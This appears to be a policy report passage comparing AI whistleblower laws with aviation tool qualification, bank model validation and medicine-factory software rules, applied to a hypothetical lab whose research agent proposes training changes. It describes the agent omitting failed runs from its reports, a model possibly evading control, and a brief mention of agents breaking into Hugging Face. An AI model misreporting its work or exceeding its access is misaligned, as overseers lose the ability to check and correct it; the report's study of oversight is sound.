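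Illinois copied most of California's rules into SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and added the state's emergency agency to those an employee can report to. It left out California's provisions on the burden of proof, legal fees and temporary court orders. SB 315's penalties don't cover retaliation, and the act gives individuals no right to sue. An employee fired in retaliation would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

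That older law is more generous in some ways. It protects any employee who tells a government agency about a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", provided she believes it in good faith, and it sets no minimum number of casualties. The Illinois General Assembly also amended it to protect anyone who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. The new clause doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so an employee who went to a newspaper might try to claim its protection. A drafting error may cause trouble, because SB 315 keeps "any covered employee report made under Section 30" out of public records, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.

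New York's RAISE Act had no whistleblower protections when Kwon and Casper compared the laws in January 2026. Staff in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which LawAI describes as broader than California's because it covers contractors and protects reports of a significant danger to even one person. The missing protections therefore matter less to a New York engineer than they might seem to, but the RAISE Act gives her no right to an anonymous reporting channel or monthly updates.

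### The EU directive and the AI Office's tool

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, has applied the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act since 2 August 2026. That directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), covers employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, job applicants and people who have left, and also protects colleagues and relatives against retaliation. If someone suffers a detriment after reporting, the court presumes it was retaliation, and the employer has to justify what it did.

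The person must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and concerned a breach that the directive covers. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically violating it. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the directive for potential whistleblowers, consider it unclear whether risks that arise only from internal deployment would count as breaches. But protection depends on what the person reasonably believed, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers in-house models. An engineer in Dublin could therefore have reasonable grounds even if a court later decided that the Act didn't apply to the agent.

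She could report inside the company, to a national authority or to an EU body. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example if they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public interest, or if an authority has taken no appropriate action within three months. California law does not explicitly protect going public, even in an emergency.

The directive works through national laws, which vary. Koivula and Koch report that the European Commission found gaps in several countries in 2024. As of 2025, according to their guide, Ireland had not yet designated an authority to receive reports about AI, which makes the AI Office's own channel more important for staff in Dublin. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models can submit documents anonymously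 in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without identifying themselves. The page doesn't give the number of reports received.

The AI Office opened the whistleblower tool in November 2025, a little over eight months before the directive's protection applied. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days, decides within 14 whether the matter falls within its powers, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

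People can use the tool to report "harmful practices" as well as violations, but the directive gives them little protection if the practice breaks no EU rule and the company finds out who reported it. The directive also covers only people whose working relationship is governed by EU law. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract could use the tool, but its confidentiality would probably be her only protection.

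### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill, would fill several of the gaps in US law. It would cover former employees and independent contractors, and protect disclosures to regulators, members of Congress and managers. Its definition of an "AI violation" includes breaches of federal law and any failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 casualties. The bill would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI.

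An employee would complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay, and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights, including an arbitration agreement.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill with senators from both parties on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. Since then, 22 groups have written in support. LegiSletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, lists no action after the referral, so the bill protected nobody then.

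### Three disclosures at the example laboratory

The table gives the likely result for an engineer in each of the laboratory's offices who tells a government one of three things. It also gives the likely result under the federal bill if Congress passed it.

| Disclosure | San Francisco | New York | Dublin | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No one can explain this training change" | Probably unprotected, unless the framework promises explanations | Possibly protected, if she can identify a danger | Doubtful | Possibly protected, if she can identify a danger |
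| "Reviewers approve without reading" | Protected if the framework promises real review | Probably the same from January 2027, if the RAISE Act covers the agent | Probably protected if the company relies on the review to manage systemic risk | Protected only if she can identify a danger |
| "The internal-use summary sent to the state is false" | Protected for any employee, if the falsehood is material | Probably protected from January 2027, if the RAISE Act covers the agent | Not protected on this basis alone | Not protected on this basis alone |

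No Californian rule requires anyone to be able to explain the proposal to drop the forum threads about medical symptoms, so the engineer can't report a violation unless the company's framework promises that someone can. Bad medical advice isn't a catastrophic risk either. Even if the definition included it, only harm from a single incident counts, and patients would be harmed separately. LawAI adds that a risk of 49 deaths would also fall short.

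New York's general law would be easier for her to use, because a danger to one patient could be enough. But she would still have to describe a specific danger, which is harder the less the laboratory understands the change, and her complaint is that nobody knows what it will do. In California she could still try the internal channel, which has a lower standard of good faith, if she honestly thought the change might help the next model evade control.

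Careless approvals are easier to report because software records them. Four hundred approvals a few seconds apart would give an engineer reasonable cause to believe that nobody was reading the changes. Under Californian law, she would have a violation to report if the company's framework promised that engineers would "review" each change for catastrophic risk, but not if it promised only that they would approve each one. An engineer in Dublin could argue that the company had told the AI Office that human review kept the risk of losing control acceptable, and that the review wasn't happening.

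Staff who made careless approvals know the most about them. In California, a company could answer a reviewer's retaliation claim by proving that it would have dismissed her anyway for approving changes unread. That would be hard to prove if other reviewers had done the same and kept their jobs.

A false summary is the clearest case in California, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and any employee with reasonable cause can report one. If the laboratory told the state that its engineers saw every test run behind a change that might affect the model's honesty, when managers knew that the agent reported only the successful ones, the statement would probably be material. SB 53 would then forbid it unless the company could show that it was reasonable and made in good faith. The engineer in Dublin would need a different basis for her report,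 because misleading California doesn't breach the AI Act. She would have one if the company had made the same claim to the AI Office.

It is hard for staff to know that the summary is false. The company sends it to the state confidentially and doesn't have to show it to the engineers, so they may never learn what it says. The people who write it may not know how the engineers work.

### Who remains exposed

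California's rules cover only employees, but LawAI notes that frontier companies often hire contractors to test models and evaluate their safety. A court might treat a contractor who works full-time for one company as an employee, but an outside evaluator could not make that argument. Illinois's new rules also cover only employees, although a separate state bill would have covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk of critical harm.

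Confidentiality agreements can't lawfully block a protected disclosure in California, Illinois or the EU, but they can still discourage one, because the employee has to judge in advance whether a court would consider it protected. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, refers to AI companies' "alleged use" of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements and argues that these agreements deter current and former staff from going to the federal government.

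Staff who are paid partly in shares can lose more money by speaking up. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and will receive shares worth $3 million if she stays for two more years. If the laboratory fired her and she won her case a year later, she would receive $800,000 in back pay, plus interest, under the federal bill. She would also get her job back with the same seniority, but might have to argue separately for any shares she had missed. None of these laws would compensate her if her report lowered the value of the shares she already owned.

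All these protections also depend on an employee noticing something. The engineer who reads only the agent's summary can't report 19 failed runs she has never heard of. An employee who has lost track of the work, as one at Anthropic admitted to doing on bad days, can tell a regulator little more than that. A rule requiring the laboratory to record every run would give staff evidence to check and, if necessary, disclose. If the laboratory let the agent merge its own changes and moved the six engineers to other work, no one there would see the changes.

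## How aviation qualifies the software tools that build software

Aviation regulators can ask a manufacturer directly about the software tools it uses to write or check an aircraft's software. The manufacturer may have to give them evidence that a tool works, even if the tool never leaves the company. At the example laboratory, outsiders may learn how the agent really works only if an employee speaks up.

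### Software levels and the tool rule

DO-178C is the main standard for software on board aircraft. RTCA, a US standards body, published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent, ED-12C. The standard isn't law, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations, and a manufacturer may propose another (FAA circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval for any alternative from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, and the alternative must be equally safe (*AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, 2017).

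The amount of work depends on the harm that a failure could cause. A safety assessment gives the software one of five levels, which Cofer (2015), in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, a talk by an engineer at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, sums up roughly like this:

- Level A: catastrophic, with everyone on board dead
- Level B: hazardous, with serious injuries
- Level C: major, with much smaller safety margins
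- Level D: minor, an annoyance to the crew
- Level E: no effect

The standard sets 71 objectives at level A. The manufacturer has to produce auditable evidence that the software meets its requirements and does nothing else.

A manufacturer must qualify a tool if nobody verifies its output and it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires. To qualify the tool, the manufacturer must show that it gives at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. For example, a program that turns descriptions of tests into step-by-step test procedures needs qualification if engineers run the procedures unchecked, but not if they verify every procedure.

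*Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* quotes a passage that describes verification as a technical assessment, typically combining reviews, analyses and tests, because testing alone can't generally show that there are no errors.

### Three criteria and five qualification levels

A companion document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool. RTCA wrote it so that other industries could use it too, as Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains. Each industry decides for itself which tools need qualification and how strictly. For aircraft, DO-178C sorts tools by the damage that a mistake in the tool could do:

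- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers a checker that could miss an error, where the manufacturer also uses the result to justify cutting back other checks or development work.
- Criterion 3 covers a checker that could miss an error, where the manufacturer relies on it only for the check it performs.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The FAA and Cofer give the same values.

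| Type of tool | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes part of the software (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checker that also justifies skipping other work (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checker used only for its own check (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The biggest step is between TQL-5 and the levels above it. At TQL-5, the manufacturer writes down what it needs the tool to do and tests that the tool does it in the setting where staff will use it, without needing any information from the tool's developer. From TQL-4 upwards, someone has to examine the tool's internals. At TQL-4, according to Pothon, the tool's requirements must describe everything it can do, with some detail about its design, and the developer must verify that the tool complies. Cofer says that tools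 at TQL-1 to TQL-4 must meet essentially the same objectives as the safety-critical software itself.

### A code generator and a checker

Suppose engineers draw a diagram of how an aircraft's control surfaces should respond to the pilot, and a program translates the diagram into level A code that goes into the aircraft unreviewed. The program must be qualified to TQL-1. Its developer has to write down every translation rule, verify that the rules are correct and test that the program follows them. The developer must also define how the program responds to abnormal input, so that it doesn't produce wrong code. The manufacturer can then skip much of the usual checking of the code against the diagram.

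If the engineers drew the wrong response in the diagram, a qualified code generator would still translate that error into code. The benefit of qualification is also modest for the effort involved. In 2015 Cofer thought a qualified code generator "does not buy you much".

Another program might read the same code and flag breaches of the company's coding rules. It can't put an error into the aircraft, but it can miss one, so it needs TQL-5. The company could test it on code with known breaches. If the company also used the program's clean results to justify dropping a separate round of tests, the program would need TQL-4.

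Pothon describes a gradual way to move from one use to the other. A company qualifies a checker at TQL-5, keeps its other checks running and records what they find. If some of those checks never find an error, the company can use that history to support a TQL-4 qualification and then drop them. The software company that He and colleagues studied let human review shrink as automated review grew. Under the aviation approach, it would first have had to show that the human reviews it was dropping found no errors.

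### The research agent as a tool

In the example laboratory, the next model corresponds to the airborne software. The laboratory would first need a level for it, which is difficult because aviation assigns levels to functions. A control surface has a known function, whereas a general-purpose model might give medical advice in one conversation and write a poem in the next. Suppose a regulator chose level B based on the medical advice.

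When the agent writes training code, it resembles the code generator, because its mistakes can end up in the product. Training code only helps to produce the finished model and isn't part of it, but DO-330 has a rule for tools that help to build other tools. If such a tool could insert an error, it needs the same qualification level as the tool it helps to build. The rule would also matter if the laboratory used the next model as its research agent, since the old agent would then have helped to build a tool.

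At level B the agent would need TQL-2. The laboratory would have to write down what counts as a correct change, then show that the agent produces only correct changes. It could do this for a narrow job such as converting files from one format to another. But "make the next model better at programming" comes with no list of rules to verify. Removing the forum threads about medical symptoms would be neither correct nor incorrect, because nobody would have written a requirement about medical text.

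When the agent runs experiments and reports the results, it resembles the checker. If the engineers relied on its reports only for the test scores, it would need qualification at TQL-5, which a laboratory could at least attempt. The laboratory would specify that each report must list every run, including failures, and then run the test with 20 useless variants that an expert for the AI Office might use. None of the AI laws in the EU, the US states or China clearly requires this test.

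If the laboratory skipped a separate medical test of the next model because of good scores on small runs, the agent would need TQL-4. The laboratory would then have to describe everything the agent can do, which nobody can do for a large language model.

The laboratory could avoid qualifying the agent by verifying its output. An engineer who approves a change after reading the agent's own summary has probably not verified it in the standard's sense, and six engineers don't have time to repeat the test runs behind 400 changes a week. Under aviation's rule, the laboratory would therefore have to either have its staff do the checking or prove that the agent can be trusted without it. Neither option requires anyone to understand why the scores rose, but verification requires someone to know what the code was supposed to do, and an approval on record doesn't show that anyone knew.

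### Reaching the tool through the product

Aviation regulators' authority comes from the aircraft, so they don't need a definition of internal deployment. Cofer defines certification as a regulator's legal recognition that a product complies with the requirements. The manufacturer names the tool in its software plan, submits the main qualification documents along with those for the product, and makes the rest available to the FAA on request. It has to produce the evidence even if the FAA chooses not to take part in the process.

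The rule does not depend on whether the manufacturer sells the tool, how many people use it or for how long. A tool that two engineers ran for a week falls under the rule if its unverified output replaced a required step. A similar rule for AI would not require anyone to decide whether that use was "extensive", a word that California and New York left undefined. The laboratory also could not avoid the duty by cutting off its Dublin office's access to the agent, because the duty would apply to the model it sold. Medicine regulators similarly oversee factory software through their rules for the medicine.

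The approach covers only work that ends up in the product. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the harm didn't depend on any later product, so a rule about tools would not have covered it. Pothon also notes that a tool qualifies only for use on a specific system. The manufacturer can reuse much of the evidence, but no regulator declares a tool safe in general.

The larger problem for AI is that neither the EU AI Act nor the state frontier laws require an authority to approve a general-purpose model before its developer sells it. Under the EU's code of practice, a company reports to the AI Office but decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. China's algorithm filing requirement comes closer, but the deadline falls after the service has launched. A legislature that wanted to copy aviation's rule on tools would first have to create an approval process that uses evidence from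 the tools, which would be a much bigger change than the rule itself.

### Where AI agents fit badly

Even with a certificate, an AI agent would fit the procedure poorly. *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page on its AI working group, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other aircraft software. A conventional checker that catches an error once will catch it again in the same code, but an agent might list all 20 runs today and only one tomorrow, so a test gives only a sample of its behaviour.

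Larger test samples give stronger evidence. If the agent left failed runs out of 1% of its reports, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 test reports without a lapse, so a clean result would be fair evidence that the true rate was below 1%. At 40 experiments a week, a 1% rate would still mean a misleading report about every two and a half weeks. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as at work.

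Agents also change often. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) warns that each new version of an AI coding tool would need requalification, which is slow and expensive. Under the FAA's circular, however, the manufacturer analyses what a change affects and repeats only the necessary checks. This saves little work after retraining, which could alter any of the agent's behaviour.

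The lack of complete requirements is the hardest problem, because DO-178C requires developers to trace every piece of code to a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft standard on machine learning, acknowledges that people can't directly understand a trained model's complex design or trace the details of that design to the model's intended functions.

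The laboratory could freeze the agent, testing one version and using it for 5,200 changes over the 13 weeks between large training runs. It would also have to freeze the agent's tools and instructions, since DO-330 requires an analysis when a tool's operating environment changes. Freezing would make testing practical, but the laboratory would be working with an older model than its competitors use, and it would still have no written standard for a good change to the training data.

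It is better to leave the agent unqualified and check its output with something simpler. Cofer suggests that instead of qualifying a code generator at TQL-1, a manufacturer could qualify a program at TQL-5 that verifies the generated code. Wagner and Cofer studied a related idea in a report for NASA. A complicated analysis tool produces a proof of each result, and a separate checker confirms the proof, so the manufacturer may need to qualify only the checker.

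Under DO-330's guidance, the checker must cover every objective that applies to the output, and the same mistake must not affect both the checker and the tool it checks. An automated reviewer built on the same model as the research agent might share the agent's mistakes. Whether a checker can cover every objective depends largely on the task. If the agent rewrites a calculation to run faster, a simple program can compare the old and new results on a large set of inputs. But no program can confirm that the next model doesn't need the medical threads until someone has specified what it should know about medicine.

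### Current work on AI in aviation

Aviation authorities have moved cautiously, and mostly on AI inside aircraft rather than AI that writes their software. The draft standard ARP6983, also called ED-324, covers only models that were trained on labelled examples and don't keep learning afterwards. Manufacturers can't use it for software above level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists the publication date as 31 December 2026. It plans a report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for mid-2027.

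The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes how the agency plans to develop methods for assuring AI. According to The Air Current, the roadmap takes an incremental approach and emphasises treating AI as a tool, not a human. *BWB and AI* (2026), a post by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, reports that no FAA rule or circular covers AI-based aircraft design. The consultancy expects the agency to judge what the AI produces as final design data under the existing rules, regardless of how the data was produced. AI-written code would then have to be verified like any other code.

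EASA (2026) is more explicit about tools. The paper, written for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, proposes that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Under the proposal, an organisation that relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", which would count against relying on the laboratory's six engineers if they approved changes they had no time to check.

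Detailed rules for generative AI will take longer, because EASA's November 2025 proposal on trustworthy AI covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative systems for a later extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Outside aviation, a draft international standard, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. EASA's test for tools applies to organisations that already hold an aviation approval, but an AI developer needs no comparable approval to train a model.

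## In-house models in banks and medicine factories

Banks and medicine manufacturers need official permission to operate, and their inspectors can ask about software that a firm uses only in-house, even if the firm never plans to sell it. US bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for the kind of scrutiny that the example laboratory's 400 weekly changes mostly lack.

### Which models a bank has to account for

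*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) was the main text on banks' models for 15 years. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with a text that explains the same main ideas more briefly.

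The 2011 guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers a formula for the probability that a borrower will default and a method for estimating how much a trading desk could lose in a day. The agencies expected banks to validate the models they built as well as those they bought.

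The laboratory's agent fits this definition poorly, because code and written summaries aren't estimates. The small test runs fit better, because the laboratory uses them to estimate how a change will affect a much larger model. This assumes that what holds in a small run also holds in a large one, and a bank supervisor would want evidence for that.

Under SR 11-7, a bank kept an inventory of its models, including those under development and those recently retired. The inventory listed each model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for developing and validating it, and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. Internal auditors checked that the inventory was complete. Kwon and Casper's circular problem, in which a regulator has to know about a system before it can ask for documents, hardly arises if the examiner can ask for the inventory first. The laboratory's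 agent would have been listed before it was put to use. A variant that needed its own validation also needed its own entry, so the laboratory couldn't have kept a much-altered agent under an old entry.

### How validation works

Validation is the work of checking that a model does what the bank intends and finding out where it fails. The 2011 guidance divided it into three parts:

- Conceptual soundness: reviewers examine the design, the assumptions and the choice of data, and compare them with alternatives.
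- Ongoing monitoring: staff check that the model still works as markets, customers and products change.
- Outcomes analysis: staff compare the model's estimates with what happened.

Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 loans will default within a year, which is 200 loans. If defaults were independent of each other, the number would fall between about 173 and 227 in 95% of years. If 260 borrowers default, the bank has to find out what the model left out. (Defaults cluster in recessions, so a real bank would use a wider range.)

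The laboratory could try the same thing with its experiments, recording the prediction drawn from each one about the next model and checking it after the large training run. But the run would combine 5,200 changes in one new model, so if that model turned out worse than predicted, the laboratory couldn't easily tell which predictions had been wrong.

Another of the agencies' recommendations suits the laboratory better. They advised banks to vary several inputs at once, because this can expose unexpected interactions. Testing the removal of the medical threads together with the filter on health articles might have revealed their joint effect, if the test included medical questions.

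The agencies also wanted documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limits and its key assumptions. That comes close to a duty to understand the model, and it applied even to models that customers never saw. The engineer who approved the removal of the threads could not have written that documentation, because she didn't know why the scores rose.

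### Effective challenge

The agencies did not think it was enough for a model's developers and users to understand it. They also wanted "effective challenge", which they defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. It depends on three conditions:

- Incentives. Challengers do better when they are separate from the developers and when their pay and the firm's culture reward them for finding faults.
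- Competence. They need the technical skill to analyse the model, and familiarity with the business that uses it.
- Influence. They need explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. One sign of influence is a record of models that the bank changed because of their findings.

According to the guidance, a model's users make weak challengers because they concentrate on whatever affects their own results and are less likely to question an outcome that benefits them. A research engineer who wants the next model to score well on programming tasks is in the same position when the agent reports that scores have gone up.

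The table applies the three conditions to the people, and one program, that might challenge the agent's proposal at the example laboratory. It adds the assumption that the laboratory has a safety team.

| Possible challenger | Incentive to find faults | Competence | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six engineers | Weak, because they want the scores to rise | Good on code, limited on what the next model loses | Strong, because they can reject any change |
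| An automated reviewer built on the same model | Uncertain, because it may share the agent's blind spots | Good on code, weak on unstated goals | Only what the company's software gives it |
| A safety team that reports to its own executive | Strong | Good, if it includes training specialists | Weak, unless it can delay a training run |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | Strong | Good, if it sees the evidence | Weak, because it can publish but not block |

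None of them meets all three conditions. The safety team could if the laboratory let it hold a change until its questions were answered. Two specialists, each examining one experiment a day, could cover ten of the laboratory's 40 weekly experiments, so they would have to choose the most important. SR 11-7 allowed for this by letting banks match the rigour of validation to a model's importance. For the medical threads, a challenger would ask for all 20 runs, repeat the successful one and test the result on medical questions. She would also have the standing to insist, which an engineer's immediate colleague may lack.

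### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, issued new guidance on model risk management. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the documents they withdrew, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, and SR 11-7.

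The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) keeps effective challenge. Challengers still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. But the agencies loosened much of the rest. They now expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they removed simple arithmetic and rule-based software from the definition of a model. They no longer expect a review at least once a year, and they accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before finishing its validation if it applies extra controls in the meantime.

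The agencies also say that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, but a footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from managing model risk badly.

Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must rely on their own risk management to decide how to control them. If the example laboratory were a bank, its research agent would therefore fall outside the guidance that best describes how to challenge it.

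Under this exclusion, if a bank uses an AI agent to write a conventional model that predicts loan defaults, the agent is out of scope but the default model is in scope. Validators should therefore examine the model's design, data and assumptions, whether a person or the agent chose them. Supervisors would oversee the agent's work through the model, much as aviation authorities oversee a code generator through the aircraft. This would not work for an AI laboratory's next model, because that model is itself generative and so also out of scope.

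An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the old framework fitted language models badly and was slowing careful adoption. It objects that the agencies removed the framework for these systems without replacing it. Examiners will still ask a bank what its effective challenge is for an AI agent, and the bank will know less about what counts as a good answer.

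### New instructions for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. An executive order had made "super intelligence" the government's term for AI. In it, the OCC advises examiners to judge a system by the consequences of failure, the agency it has been given and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

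The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* reports that, under the framework, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, modify or halt what the system does, and that clicking an approval button may not count as meaningful oversight. The laboratory's six engineers most obviously lack capacity, a condition missing from the 2011 list, because they have at most 36 minutes for each change. They also lack information if the agent leaves failed runs out of its report.

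Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), another law firm's summary, adds that a single validation may not be enough for systems that change through updates or new prompts. Examiners can sort uses into four risk tiers by weighing seven factors, including reversibility, autonomy and explainability. Removing documents from training data is hard to reverse after the large training run and hard to explain, which would push the agent toward a higher risk tier. However, examiners also weigh the effect on customers or finances, and the agent affects customers indirectly. An examiner looking only at the agent's immediate actions might treat it as a drafting tool.

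The framework doesn't bind banks. Steptoe reports that it creates no new supervisory expectations and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

The framework could reach AI developers indirectly, because many banks buy AI from them. The OCC encourages banks to consider whether a supplier must give advance notice of material changes to its models. If the example laboratory sold its next model to a large bank, the bank might ask how the laboratory had tested it and who had chosen the training data. But the laboratory would have to answer only if its contract required it, and could otherwise decline to describe the agent.

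### How supervisors check compliance with guidance

A bank can't be fined simply for ignoring guidance. Supervisors rely on examinations, which the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre in London, describes as the source of nearly all their feedback to banks. A team of up to a dozen people may spend six to twelve weeks on one, requesting documents, asking what they mean and following up. If the examiners find a serious weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that the bank fix it, and can escalate to enforcement if it doesn't.

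This gave SR 11-7 a good deal of force in practice. According to the American Banker article, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was in effect a rule.

Supervisors have since set a higher threshold for criticizing banks. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* describes revisions that focus examiners on issues that materially affect a bank's safety, soundness or compliance with the law. The OCC can still act against a large bank for practices it would tolerate in a small one. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap such policies, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

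Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that examiners from the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC are asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether the banks can audit the agents' decisions and how they would shut the agents down. The questions cover uses, such as cyber defence, that may never involve a customer.

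### When validation becomes a formality

The best-known failure came less than a year after the agencies published SR 11-7. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase approved a new model for estimating how much one of its investment portfolios could lose in a day. The bank's task force reported in 2013 that the reviewers had concentrated on the method and on test results supplied by the unit that wanted the model. They didn't compare its estimates with the old model's, reasoning that the new one was more sophisticated. The new model produced much lower estimates of risk, partly because a spreadsheet formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year.

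JPMorgan had independent reviewers who could reject a model, and SR 11-7 already advised banks to run old and new models side by side and warned against relying on a model's developer as the only source of evidence. The reviewers' mistake was to compare one part of the developer's account with another, like an engineer who checks that an agent's charts match the agent's summary.

Routine can also replace judgement. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the OCC has clarified that community banks don't need to validate their models every year, correcting earlier misreadings of the guidance. An examiner can easily count yearly validations, but the count doesn't show whether anyone learned anything about the model. The same would be true of a rule that required an AI laboratory to validate its agent every quarter.

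### Software in medicine factories

European medicine manufacturers must follow the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. Annex 11 of the guide covers any computerised system a factory uses in regulated work, whether the company bought it or wrote it. The company must validate each system for its intended use, which means writing down what the system has to do, testing that it does so and keeping the evidence for inspectors. If software replaces manual work, the change must not lower product quality or raise the overall risk of the process.

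A medicine factory might use a camera system to look for cracks in glass vials. The company might require the system to reject at least 99.5% of cracked vials, then test it on vials already known to be cracked or intact. If engineers change the software, they have to assess the change and may have to repeat the tests.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 on AI for consultation, along with a revised Annex 11. Comments closed in October 2025. The draft is not binding unless the Commission adopts it, and the final wording may differ. It covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models should not be used in these applications. If they are used elsewhere,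 a qualified person must take responsibility for whether the output is suitable.

The laboratory's agent would fail these conditions because it is generative. A regulator who copied the draft for AI research would therefore have to ban the agent from critical work or classify its work as non-critical. If the work were classified as non-critical, the six engineers would remain responsible for the output.

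Two other parts of the draft would transfer more easily. The first requires a company to test a model on data that played no part in developing it, and to control who has access to those data. If a separate team at the laboratory had tested the agent's one lucky variant on fresh tasks, the variant would have had only a one in 20 chance of passing again, so the engineer would have been protected even without knowing about the 19 failures.

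The other is the draft's treatment of the human reviewer. A company may test a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision. If it does, it must define that person's responsibility, keep records of the reviews and monitor her training and performance as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk, she may have to check every output. The company therefore needs evidence that human review works before treating it as a safeguard. For the laboratory, this might mean planting known faults among the 400 weekly changes and measuring how many the engineers catch.

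The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) completed its guidance on computer software assurance in September 2025. The guidance applies to makers of medical devices, not medicines, and covers software used in production and in quality systems. A manufacturer identifies the software's purpose, works out whether a failure could foreseeably make a device unsafe, and chooses tests to match the risk. Software that controls a critical production step needs more rigorous testing than software that tracks staff training. Manufacturers had long complained that validation produced paperwork at the expense of testing, and the FDA accepts lighter records for low-risk software.

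### Assumptions or fitness for use

Bank supervisors want people to understand a model's assumptions and limits, whereas medicine inspectors want proof that software is fit for a stated use. A factory could show that its camera finds 99.5% of cracks without anyone knowing how the model recognises one. But draft Annex 22 also calls for companies to record which features of an image influenced a decision, so that a reviewer can see whether the model responded to the crack or to a reflection. The 2026 bank guidance has moved closer to the medicine inspectors' approach, stating that comparing a complex model with other models may be more practical than examining the theory behind it.

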